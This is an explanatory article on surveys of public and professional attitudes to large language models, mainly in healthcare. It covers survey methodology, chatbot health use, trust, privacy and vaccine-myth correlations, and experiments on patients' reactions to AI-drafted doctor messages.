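# Public and professional attitudes to large language models in healthcare, education and public services

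## What do these surveys ask about, and whom do they ask?

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text to write, summarise and answer questions in ordinary language. Most people use LLMs through chatbots, programs they converse with in writing or speech, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hospitals, schools and government offices soon began to try LLMs for reading and writing, which make up a large part of their work. By February 2026, 44% of US adults used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan American research organisation. Over the same years, researchers have asked patients, students, parents and citizens, and the professionals who serve them, what they think of using LLMs in healthcare, education and public services.

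### The technology and its uses

During training, an LLM learns to predict how a text continues. To produce an answer, the model uses the words so far to compute a probability for every possible next word fragment; the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers then train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, to make them useful as well as fluent. This basic procedure does not check sentences against the facts, although many current products also search the web or documents that a hospital or ministry supplies. A wrong answer can therefore read as smoothly as a right one, which is why so many questionnaires include an item on accuracy.

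In healthcare, people ask chatbots about things like symptoms or blood tests, often with no clinician involved. Clinicians use LLMs to draft portal messages, which they exchange with patients through a health provider's secure website or app. They also use ambient scribes, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to check. Teachers use LLMs to plan lessons and mark work, and students use them as tutors. Public-sector staff use them to draft letters and reports, and some governments are testing chatbots that answer citizens' enquiries. For instance, the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* lists an experiment called GOV.UK Chat among its examples.

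These uses differ in whether a professional can check the LLM's output first. A doctor can correct a drafted message before the patient sees it, and a teacher can throw away a bad lesson plan, but nobody checks a chatbot's answer before it reaches someone asking about chest pain. A person may reasonably welcome an LLM for one use and refuse it for another, so we can infer little about attitudes to other uses from a finding about one.

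### Who answers

Surveys of the general public include many people who have never encountered the LLM use they are asked about and have to imagine it. Patients, students and parents can describe a service they know, but researchers often recruit them from a single hospital or university. Professionals answer about their own work, where an LLM may save them an hour of typing or leave them responsible for its mistakes. These groups overlap. A nurse is sometimes also a patient, and may like LLM-drafted notes at work but dislike getting an LLM-drafted message at home.

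People who use a service do not always know whether it involved AI. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), a questionnaire on AI and health, the question about this begins "To the best of your knowledge" and allows the answer "Not sure". The answers to it can only show what patients have noticed or heard.

Many questions also go to only some of the respondents. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026 whether they used chatbots for any of eight health-related reasons, and 34% did. Only those users rated how helpful the information was, and 47% of them, or about 16% of all adults, chose "extremely" or "very" helpful. People who had tried chatbots and given them up, or had never wanted to try them, were not asked to rate it.

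### Use, acceptance, trust and concern

Researchers measure use, acceptance, trust and concern, which are easy to confuse. Use is what people report doing with LLMs. Acceptance is their stated willingness to have an LLM used for a given task, and it can be unenthusiastic. For example, a patient may put up with an ambient scribe because the doctor seems to need it. Trust is belief that the output, or the organisation behind it, is reliable. Concern is stated worry, which people can have even if they also believe in the benefits.

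Ruth, an invented patient, is 61 and takes tablets for high blood pressure. Most weeks she asks a chatbot to explain something in her test results, so she is a regular user. She trusts it to explain a potassium reading but would never trust it on a dose. When a researcher asks whether her doctor's practice may use an LLM to draft replies to her messages, she says no, because she wants to hear from the doctor who knows her. She also ticks "very concerned" because she doesn't know who keeps her questions. Newspapers could correctly count her as either an adopter or an opponent.

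Many people are both enthusiastic and worried about AI chatbots. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025, using separate statements to measure the two feelings. They found that 77% agreed they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% agreed they felt worried about the potential risks. Those shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% of the sample must have agreed with both. A single question running from "positive" to "negative" would have put many of these people in the middle, indistinguishable from people with no opinion. Trust also varied by topic, with 71% trusting LLMs at least somewhat for information about public services but only 38% for advice on personal relationships.

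### Scales and experiments

The most common answer format is the five-point agreement scale. Respondents read a statement, such as "I would be comfortable with my doctor using an LLM to write notes", and choose between strongly disagree, disagree, neither, agree and strongly agree. Researchers then either report the percentage who agree or strongly agree, or number the answers from 1 to 5 and report the average. The average can hide disagreement. If half the sample strongly agrees and half strongly disagrees, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had chosen "neither".

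Answer scales vary between surveys. Pew Research Center measured helpfulness and comfort on five-point scales from "extremely" to "not at all", and randomly varied which end came first to guard against people favouring whatever is at the top of a list. Enock and Margetts used a four-point scale with no midpoint for their statements, so an undecided person had to lean one way.

Ordinary questions of this kind show what people think but are poor at showing why. To find out why, researchers use a vignette experiment, in which they randomly give respondents different versions of a described case. Suppose they show 2,000 people the same reply to a patient's question, telling a random half that a doctor wrote it and the other half that an AI did. Because the split is random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, apart from chance differences. If 60% of the "doctor" group and 52% of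 the "AI" group are satisfied, then attributing the reply to an AI rather than a doctor lowered satisfaction by about eight percentage points. Researchers can also vary several details at once, such as whether a doctor checked the reply and how serious the illness is, and estimate the effect of each. However, respondents are judging a paragraph about somebody else's illness, and they may react differently to a message about their own.

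### Samples and the margin of error

In a probability sample, researchers select respondents at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. Kikuchi and colleagues drew their sample from a standing panel recruited this way. Since 2018, the panel's organisers have written to randomly chosen addresses on the US Postal Service's list, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. They invite the adult in each household whose birthday comes next to join.

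An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for a small payment. The company that runs the panel often selects the sample to match the population on a few traits. Enock and Margetts recruited through one such company, Prolific, which matched the sample to the UK on age, gender and region, but not on every trait. In their sample, 59% had a university degree and 89% called their own digital skills good or very good. The Administration for Children and Families (2024), a US government agency, points out that people without internet access cannot join an online opt-in panel. In Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), estimates from opt-in samples differed from official figures by 5.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for probability panels.

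A convenience sample consists of people who were easy to reach, such as the patients in one waiting room or the teachers who clicked on a link in a newsletter. A hospital can learn a good deal about its own patients from such a sample, but nobody can say how far the figures apply elsewhere.

Only the probability sample comes with a proper margin of error. Suppose a share *p* of the population holds some view. If researchers drew many random samples of *n* people each, the shares they found would scatter around *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of the samples would land within 1.96 standard deviations of the truth. The scatter is widest when opinion divides evenly. At *p* = 0.5 the margin is 1.96 × 0.5/√*n*, or

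margin of error ≈ 0.98/√*n*.

For the June 2026 sample, √3,488 is about 59.1, so the margin is 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. Kikuchi and colleagues publish 1.8. Their figure is slightly larger because they deliberately included extra Asian Americans, then weighted the answers so that each group counted in proportion to its real size, and uneven weighting reduces precision. For a result near 25%, such as the share of adults who use chatbots to find out what is causing their symptoms, the simple formula gives 1.4 points.

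Smaller groups have wider margins of error. For the survey's 569 respondents aged 18 to 29, the formula gives 4.1 points and the published figure is 4.7. A ten-point gap between young adults and everyone else is therefore worth reporting, but a three-point gap is not. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The margin is also wider for a difference between two groups than for either group alone. In a vignette experiment with 1,000 people in each group, the margin on the difference is about 4.4 points, which the invented eight-point effect above would clearly exceed.

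The margin of error covers only chance variation in who was selected. About 12% of the people whom the panel's recruiters approached answered the recruitment survey; 74% of those agreed to join, 40% of the joiners were still active in June 2026, and 86% of the panellists whom Kikuchi and colleagues invited took part. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of 3%. Weighting corrects some of the resulting bias, but only for traits that researchers can compare with reliable figures. This survey's weights include education and frequency of internet use, but not liking for new technology.

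The margin-of-error formula is not valid for opt-in samples, because nobody knows each person's chance of being included. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), states that the margin does not apply to them, and Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quoted AAPOR's guidance that reporting one is "misleading". Opt-in samples are more useful for vignette experiments, because respondents within the sample are randomly assigned to different versions of the vignette. The comparison between versions is fair even if the respondents are keener on technology than the wider population, though the effect may be larger or smaller in that population.

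### When the question says "AI"

Many questionnaires ask about "AI" and never mention LLMs. *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (Government Digital Service, 2025) shows how broad the term is in government, where it includes computer vision and speech recognition as well as generative AI that writes text. A program that looks for tumours on a scan is usually an image-recognition system, and software that assesses eligibility for a benefit may only calculate a score. Neither need contain an LLM, and people have different reasons for liking or fearing each.

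Pew Research Center used both terms in June 2026, asking some questions about "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT" and others about "AI" in a person's healthcare, with examples ranging from appointment scheduling and note-taking to the analysis of X-rays. Four months earlier, its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) included AI thermostats, doorbells and vacuum cleaners along with chatbots. When Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *What do Americans think AI is?*, asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind, about three in ten named chatbots, 6% named generative AI or LLMs, and 8% named robots and science fiction. So even in 2026, most people's answers about "AI" were not clearly about LLMs.

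The difference between AI in general and LLMs matters more in older surveys. General surveys of attitudes to AI go back at least to 2017, when hardly anyone outside the field had used an LLM. Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* covered 17 uses, from cancer scans to driverless cars, and ChatGPT came out two weeks into its fieldwork in late 2022. Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023) reviewed this early research and concluded that "There isn't one 'AI'", because people judged each technology separately. Until 2026, Pew Research Center introduced a regular question on awareness by describing AI as something that learns human tasks, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures" (Pew Research Center, 2026).

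Survey questions about LLMs became common from 2023, as people got to know chatbots. The best questions leave little room for confusion about which tools they cover. Enock and Margetts first described AI chatbots as programs that generate text, speech or images in response to prompts. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and others as examples, and told respondents that they did not mean voice assistants like Alexa and Siri.

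## Do people trust chatbots with their own health questions?

About a third of American adults now ask chatbots health questions. Nearly all of these users find the answers at least somewhat helpful, but few call them highly accurate, and most worry about the privacy of the medical details they type in. The best evidence comes from surveys by Pew Research Center and KFF, an American nonprofit that studies health policy, both of which use probability samples.

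### How many people ask, and why

KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026, and 32% had asked an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Of all respondents, 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health, so about 13% must have asked about both. Far more had consulted a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). But many search engines now put an AI-written summary above their results, so some of that 68% probably read an LLM's answer without counting it as using AI.

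The use of chatbots for health questions has grown quickly. In May 2026, 29% of the 2,480 adults surveyed by KFF (2026) said they used AI tools or chatbots for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. Over the same two years, weekly use rose from 13% to 20%, and the share who never asked chatbots about health fell from 63% to 41% (KFF, 2026). Each sample had more than 2,400 people, so these changes are too large to be due to chance.

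Estimates of use depend heavily on how the question is asked. In May, a further 31% said they used chatbots for health "occasionally". Adding them to the monthly users gives about 60%, nearly double the 32% who reported any such use in the past year when KFF polled in late winter. Use cannot have doubled in ten weeks, so a question about frequency probably prompts people to count occasional queries they would otherwise forget. More use has not brought more enthusiasm for AI in medicine generally. In a poll for Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center, 42% were open to AI in their own care, down from 52% in 2024 (HealthDay, 2026).

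People's reasons are mostly practical. Among KFF's health users in early 2026, 65% gave wanting quick information or support as a major reason, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, 36% felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and 28% had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found similar reasons among the 1,919 people in its sample who used chatbots for any purpose. 55% used them to get health information quickly and 50% to work out what was causing symptoms. Many were following up on something a professional had told them, with 42% wanting to learn more about a diagnosis and 39% wanting to understand lab results.

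### What users think of the answers

Kikuchi and colleagues asked the health users in that June sample to rate the information they got from chatbots. Nearly all found it helpful, but 48% chose only "somewhat helpful", the lowest of the three positive ratings. Another 47% chose one of the two higher ratings, and 5% found the information not too helpful or not at all helpful.

People who get health information from chatbots rate it higher for convenience than for accuracy. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, published in April 2026, reports an October 2025 survey of 5,111 adults, who rated each source they used. Among those who got health information from chatbots, 48% called it extremely or very convenient and 41% called it extremely or very easy to understand. Only 18% called it highly accurate, 23% called it not too accurate or not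 at all accurate, and most of the rest fell in between. By comparison, 65% of people who got information from doctors and other providers rated it highly accurate, as did 48% of those who used major health websites.

Surveys that ask directly about trust give different results, and much of the difference probably comes from their answer options. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, reported a survey of more than 5,500 adults that Gallup ran with West Health between October and December 2025. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 33% trusted its accuracy, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither. Only 4% trusted it strongly. A user who partly trusts a chatbot can choose "a fair amount"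 in KFF's survey, but may well choose neither trust nor distrust in Gallup's. Neither result suggests that many users believe everything a chatbot tells them.

Overall public trust in chatbots for health has hardly changed. KFF found that 29% of adults trusted them in June 2024, when far fewer people used them for health. Combining KFF's figures for users and non-users in proportion to their numbers gives about 33% in early 2026, and the four-point difference could easily be chance. Users trust chatbots much more than non-users do. Only 18% of people who had not used AI for physical health trusted it on health. In Pew Research Center's October survey, 45% of the most frequent users rated the information highly accurate, compared with 13% of other users. Good experiences may have increased users' trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have used them more. Surveys that question people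 only once can't separate these explanations.

People can reasonably find a source helpful without trusting it much. Suppose Ruth, the invented patient with high blood pressure, asks a chatbot about her potassium result. It explains what potassium does and suggests two questions for her doctor. She gains something by asking them, even if part of the explanation is wrong. Raynes and Maese found that 46% of users felt more confident talking to a provider because of AI, and 22% thought it had helped them spot a problem earlier.

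Trust in chatbots also depends on what people compare them with. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports on a survey of 1,096 adults conducted in October 2025 by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Only 6% trusted AI more than their own healthcare provider and another 15% trusted it equally, but nearly half trusted it at least as much as what they saw on social media. Late at night, social media or a search engine may be the only realistic alternative to a chatbot. About half said that clear sourcing would make them more confident in AI health information, though a third said that nothing would.

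None of these ratings measures how often chatbots are wrong. People usually ask because they don't know the answer, so they will notice a mistake only if it clashes with something they know or a doctor corrects it later. In Raynes and Maese's survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. The true share could be higher or lower, because some people will have missed bad advice and others will have misjudged good advice. By May 2026, 56% of adults told KFF they were confident they could tell true from false health information from chatbots, as did 69% of those who used chatbots for health at least monthly. Only 14% of adults were "very" confident, and KFF did not test whether respondents could tell the difference.

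### Access to care, low stakes and checking with a doctor

Some people who doubt chatbots use them anyway because they have no better source. In KFF's early 2026 poll, 19% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was being unable to afford a provider, and 18% said it was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave the second reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Raynes and Maese found that in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

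Poor access to care is a good explanation for why some people use chatbots for health questions, but it can't be the main reason overall. Kikuchi and colleagues found that college graduates and people with upper incomes, who should have the least trouble seeing a doctor, were more likely than others to use chatbots for health. The evidence on insurance is mixed. Pew Research Center found in October 2025 that uninsured people were more likely to get health information from chatbots after accounting for age and income, while KFF found no difference by insurance in the use of AI for physical health.

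In June 2026, 22% of all adults, or nearly two-thirds of health users, told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots to get health information at little or no cost, but this does not show that they were unable to afford a doctor. All these figures are American, and 11% of adults in KFF's May sample had no health insurance, so cost may matter much less in countries where seeing a doctor is free.

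A second possibility is that people save chatbots for questions where a wrong answer would do little harm. Raynes and Maese give this some support, since the most common topic among recent users was nutrition or exercise, at 59%. But 58% had asked about physical symptoms, 46% about the side effects of medication and 38% about a diagnosis or medical condition. The symptoms category covers both a runny nose and a numb arm, so it doesn't show how serious those questions were. KFF found that 16% of all adults had used AI in the past year to help them decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. This is probably the riskiest use, because someone who is falsely reassured may never see a clinician who could correct the mistake.

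Checking with a professional would make a chatbot's errors less dangerous, and most users see one at some point. Raynes and Maese found that 59% of recent users used AI for research before seeing a doctor and 56% did so afterwards. Few people start with a chatbot. In a YouGov poll of people who had signed up to its panel, AI was the first source of health information for 11% of Millennials and a smaller share of other generations.

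However, KFF found that about four in ten of those who had used AI for physical health did not later follow up with a doctor or other provider, while 58% did. Among all adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about their physical health and then not followed up, around twice the share among older adults. Many of them may not have needed to, if they had asked about protein or a mild cold.

More worrying, 14% of recent users in Raynes and Maese's survey said that information or advice from AI had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese put this at 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. They found that 25% of adults had ever used AI for health, and 14% of 25% is 3.5% of adults, or a little over nine million people. Even the smaller number means a lot of missed appointments. Some of those visits would have been unnecessary and others would have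 mattered, but we can't tell how many of each from patients' own reports.

Each explanation accounts for part of the pattern, but convenience accounts for more, since it is the top reason in both KFF's and Pew Research Center's surveys, including among people with good access to care.

### Worrying about privacy and uploading anyway

In KFF's early 2026 poll, 77% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of personal medical information that people give to AI tools. Similar majorities of each age group and of those who used AI for health shared this concern. Yet 41% of those who used AI for health, or 13% of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes. Among all adults under 30, 19% had done so.

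Of the people who had uploaded their records to a chatbot, 65% were concerned about privacy, though only a quarter were "very concerned". This means that about 8% of all American adults have both given a chatbot their medical information and worried about it. They may have decided that an explanation today was worth an uncertain risk later. Someone with an abnormal blood test knows she must share the result for a chatbot to explain it, but she can only guess what a company might do with it.

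When Pew Research Center asked its health users how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 29% said extremely or very comfortable, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable (Kikuchi et al.). The "somewhat comfortable" group could easily include both people who have already uploaded a scan report and people who never would.

Several technology companies have launched health products that invite users to connect their medical records, and some say they won't train models on conversations in those products. Such promises might reassure some people, since four in ten adults in Burke-Garcia's survey said strong privacy protections would make them more confident in AI health information.

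### Loneliness, depression and stress

Mental health is a separate case because a person may want company from the chatbot as well as information. In KFF's early 2026 poll, 11% of adults had used AI in the past year for advice or coping skills for mental health, and 9% had discussed personal concerns with it as they might with a companion. Among adults aged 18 to 29, 28% had used AI for mental health information or advice, compared with 18% of those aged 30 to 49 and 8% of those aged 50 and over.

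Access to care seems to matter more in the use of AI for mental health than for physical health. Among uninsured adults, 30% had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. Black adults (21%) and Hispanic adults (19%) were also more likely to have done so than White adults (12%). Younger and Hispanic adults are more likely to be uninsured, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

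KFF found that 85% of people who had asked AI about mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the responses. Of these users, 62% trusted AI to give reliable information on the subject, compared with 16% of people who had not used it this way. Among users, 42% followed up with a mental health professional, while 58% followed up with a professional about physical health. The mental health figures are rough because they come from only 234 users and have a margin of error of eight points.

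The wider public is gloomier. In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked all respondents whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support:

| Support for | Help more | Hurt more | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Loneliness | 19% | 39% | 14% | 27% |
| Depression | 17% | 36% | 14% | 33% |
| Stress | 22% | 29% | 18% | 31% |

For loneliness and depression, about twice as many people expected chatbots to hurt as to help. People were more evenly divided on stress, perhaps because it sounds like a milder problem. About three in ten were unsure on each question, as were at least four in ten people aged 65 and over. Asian Americans were the exception to the general pessimism, as 37% thought chatbots did more to help people with loneliness and 25% thought they did more to hurt.

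Young adults use chatbots for mental health more than any other age group, yet 49% of those under 30 told Pew Research Center that chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness. These findings are compatible because, if 28% of young adults use AI for mental health, the 49% could all be among the 72% who do not. A user might also think that a chatbot helps her with a bad week at work but would harm a friend who had stopped seeing people. Pew Research Center asked about "people who use them", so the answers are opinions about others and don't measure what happens to users. Many respondents will have been thinking of news stories about chatbots and suicide.

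### Chatbot users and vaccine myths

If chatbots often misled people about health, regular users might believe more false claims. In its May 2026 poll, KFF (2026) asked about four vaccine myths, including the claim that scientists have proved that measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccines cause autism in children. Among adults who used AI for health information at least weekly, 35% said this was "definitely true" or "probably true", compared with 20% of those who never used it for health. With about 500 weekly users and 1,000 never-users, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of around five points, assuming simple random sampling, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

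The gap remained when KFF accounted for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship. Weekly AI users were also more likely to accept the claims that measles vaccines are more dangerous than measles and that mRNA vaccines, which include some COVID-19 vaccines, can change a person's DNA. KFF did not report the same link for the claim that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus. Most people who accepted any of the myths did so tentatively, and fewer than one in ten adults called any of them definitely true.

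This correlation does not show that chatbots cause false beliefs. Most people who know the autism myth probably heard it somewhere else, since 66% of adults had heard it and only 20% used AI weekly for health. Weekly chatbot users who believe the myth may have picked it up on social media. Weekly users of social media for health information were even more likely to lean towards the myth (37%, against 16% of those who never used it), and Pew Research Center found in October 2025 that 61% of people who got health information from chatbots at least sometimes also got it from social media.

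Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who already distrust doctors or official advice may turn to other sources, including chatbots. KFF found that adults without a provider they trusted to answer health questions were nearly twice as likely as others to lean towards the claim about COVID-19 deaths (46% against 24%). Researchers can control for age or party, but they can't fully control for a general suspicion of medicine unless they have measured it well.

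KFF recorded how often people used AI, which doesn't show what chatbots told them about vaccines. Regular users might have believed the myths even more without a chatbot to correct them. To test this, researchers could measure people's beliefs, randomly assign some to ask a chatbot about vaccines and others to use a search engine or read nothing, and measure their beliefs again a few weeks later.

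## How do patients react when AI drafts a doctor's messages?

Unlike people who ask a chatbot a health question, patients who message their doctor may not know when AI has drafted the answer. In many American health systems, software passes a patient's portal message to an LLM, which drafts a reply for a clinician to edit, send or delete. By September 2024, about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using this feature in MyChart, a portal that nearly all US hospitals have. Many of their patients did not know this, according to a New York Times report quoted by ClearHealthCosts (2024). In experiments, people tend to rate LLM-written replies above doctors' own, but they rate any reply a little lower when they believe AI wrote it.

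### The Duke experiment

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues measured these two reactions separately in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025). In late 2023 they approached 2,511 members of a volunteer patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 responded. Nearly all the committee's members were current or former Duke patients.

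The researchers sent each respondent three vignettes over three weeks, each with a patient's message and a reply. One message asked for a repeat prescription, one asked about a side effect, and one concerned a scan that might show cancer. The reply came either from doctors, who wrote as they normally would, or from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already dated. Doctors checked the AI replies for accuracy and changed very little. The researchers told respondents that a human wrote the reply, that AI wrote it, or nothing about the author. The combinations of topic, author and disclosure made 18 versions.

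The researchers deliberately made some disclosures false, crediting a doctor's reply to AI or an AI reply to a doctor. If every disclosure had been true, readers' liking for a text and dislike of its label could have cancelled each other out, and the researchers would have seen no effect.

On a five-point scale, respondents rated their satisfaction 0.30 points higher for AI-written replies than for human ones (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.37). They also rated AI replies 0.28 points higher for usefulness and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. Most respondents agreed that they were satisfied with the replies, 85% for the AI's and 76% for the doctors'.

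Whether the disclosure named AI or a human had a smaller effect. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when it named AI (interval 0.05 to 0.22). We would see the same average drop if 13 in every 100 people chose an answer one step lower and the rest didn't change theirs. Even when the disclosure named AI, 78% were satisfied, compared with 82% when it named a human.

We can combine the two effects because Cavalier and colleagues found no interaction between author and disclosure, meaning that the AI label cost about the same whoever had written the text. Let *b* be the average satisfaction with a human reply labelled as human. Set *A* to 1 if AI wrote the reply and 0 if a human did, and *L* to 1 if the label names AI and 0 if it names a human. Then

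satisfaction ≈ *b* + 0.30*A* − 0.13*L*.

An AI reply labelled as AI scores 0.17 points higher (0.30 − 0.13) than a human reply labelled as human. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the margin of error is about 0.11, so the advantage is probably real but could be very small. Cavalier and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to detect an interaction. If there is one, the 0.17 would be slightly off.

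Hospitals that already use AI drafts must choose between an AI label and no label. Satisfaction was only 0.09 points lower with an AI label than with no label, and the interval (0.01 to 0.17) almost reached zero. Respondents were about equally satisfied with no label and with a human label. Cavalier and colleagues suggest this may be because people assume a doctor wrote the message unless told otherwise, but they did not ask respondents who they thought had written it.

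The topic made no clear difference to the penalty, though the researchers had expected people to mind AI less for a repeat prescription than for a possible cancer. They suspected that patients did not yet have enough experience of AI in medicine to make such distinctions.

The 0.30-point advantage for AI text is less certain than the label penalty, because GPT-3.5's replies tended to be longer and more detailed than the doctors'. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026), a review of research on empathy, cites two studies in which holding an LLM to a clinician's usual length lowered its empathy ratings. Doctors might close much of the gap if they had time to write longer replies, but hospitals bought the software because doctors lack that time.

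The respondents were also unusual in that their median age was 57 and about 80% of those whose education was on file had a degree. They were only imagining themselves as the patient, and what they saw differed slightly from what patients receive. In hospital pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026), clinicians used few of the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use.

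### Who wrote it, and who people think wrote it

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) used a simpler version of the same design. They took 65 questions posted on AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. The answers came from an earlier study by Ayers and colleagues (2023). Each participant read one question and one answer, believing either that a physician or that a chatbot had written the answer, and imagined having asked the question. The analysis covered 1,454 American adults from two opt-in platforms.

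Average ratings, from 1 to 5, were as follows:

| Rating | Chatbot text, "chatbot" label | Chatbot text, "physician" label | Physician text, "chatbot" label | Physician text, "physician" label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Empathy | 3.30 | 3.65 | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| Quality | 3.94 | 4.19 | 3.10 | 3.22 |
| Trust | 3.58 | 3.94 | 2.76 | 3.12 |

Averaged across both labels, chatbot text scored about 1.0 point higher than physician text for empathy. Averaged across both texts, the physician label raised scores by about 0.3 points. As at Duke, there was no sign of an interaction between text and label, and correctly labelled chatbot answers scored higher than correctly labelled physician answers, here by 0.72 points. The label affected ratings of trust (0.36 points) more than ratings of quality (about 0.2), so some people apparently thought an answer was good but were less willing to rely on it if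 it was labelled as a chatbot's.

The gap between the physicians' and the chatbot's answers is much larger than at Duke, and the forum probably explains a lot of it. These physicians were answering strangers without pay, with no medical record to consult and no continuing responsibility for the person. Student coders who did not know who wrote each answer rated how hurried it seemed, and the physicians' answers scored 2.42 out of 3, compared with 1.11 for the chatbot's. Ruben and colleagues say that such answers probably don't fairly represent how doctors write to their own patients.

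The estimate of the label's effect also has a weakness. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded those who failed any of three checks, including one on whether they remembered who had supposedly written the answer. Of those who remained, 978 had seen a physician label and only 476 a chatbot label. If the groups started at about the same size, the checks removed far more people from the chatbot group, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable. The label penalty is still believable because it also appears in experiments that kept nearly all their participants.

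### When a doctor is involved as well

A clinician is supposed to check each AI draft, so the most relevant label would mention both the AI and the doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) tested such a label in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. They wrote four exchanges between a patient and a medical platform, on colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux and giving up smoking. Everyone read the same text, credited to a human doctor, to AI, or to a human doctor working with AI. The first experiment had 1,050 participants from about 60 countries, and the second had 1,230 from the UK.

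Saying that a doctor was involved didn't improve ratings of AI advice. In the first experiment, participants rated advice labelled as AI 0.28 standard deviations less reliable than advice labelled as human, and advice labelled as coming from a doctor with AI 0.29 less reliable. (This measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual ratings. At 0.28, about 61% of ratings for human advice would be above the average for AI advice, compared with 50% if there were no difference.) The results for empathy were similar. In the second experiment, people were also less willing to follow advice if the label mentioned AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. The label didn't affect how easy they found the advice to understand, so they were not simply rating AI advice lower on every measure.

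Doctors may lose some standing by saying they use AI at all. In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements were alike except that one version did not mention AI, while the other three mentioned that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5:

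| Rating | No mention of AI | Administration | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to book | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every version of the advertisement that mentioned AI scored significantly below the one that didn't, by 0.16 to 0.41 standard deviations, with the largest drops in willingness to book. The three uses of AI did not differ significantly from one another. Surprisingly, even using AI for administration, which need not involve medical judgement, made a doctor seem less competent. Perhaps people wonder why a doctor would advertise it. No version mentioned another kind of software, so part of the drop may be a reaction to technology in general.

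When asked directly, many people say they would rather the doctor worked alone. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, Kirchberger (2026) asked 524 US adults in November 2025 which approach they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Most (63%) chose the doctor's own expertise, while 27% chose a doctor who then used AI as a second opinion, and 8% chose AI first with a doctor checking. Most respondents (81%) were also very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely too much on AI "without critically questioning" its results.

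These percentages are rough at best. The sample was opt-in, 65% male and only 4% under 30, and half the respondents had household incomes of at least $125,000. The wording about uncritical doctors also encourages respondents to express worry. All 524 answered a question about how their doctor had reacted when they brought up information from AI, although many had surely never done so, which casts doubt on the other answers. Respondents could pick only the approach they trusted *most*, so the 63% includes people who would be happy with a second opinion from AI. People can also prefer doctors for diagnosis and still prefer an LLM's writing.

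### Newer studies and real patients

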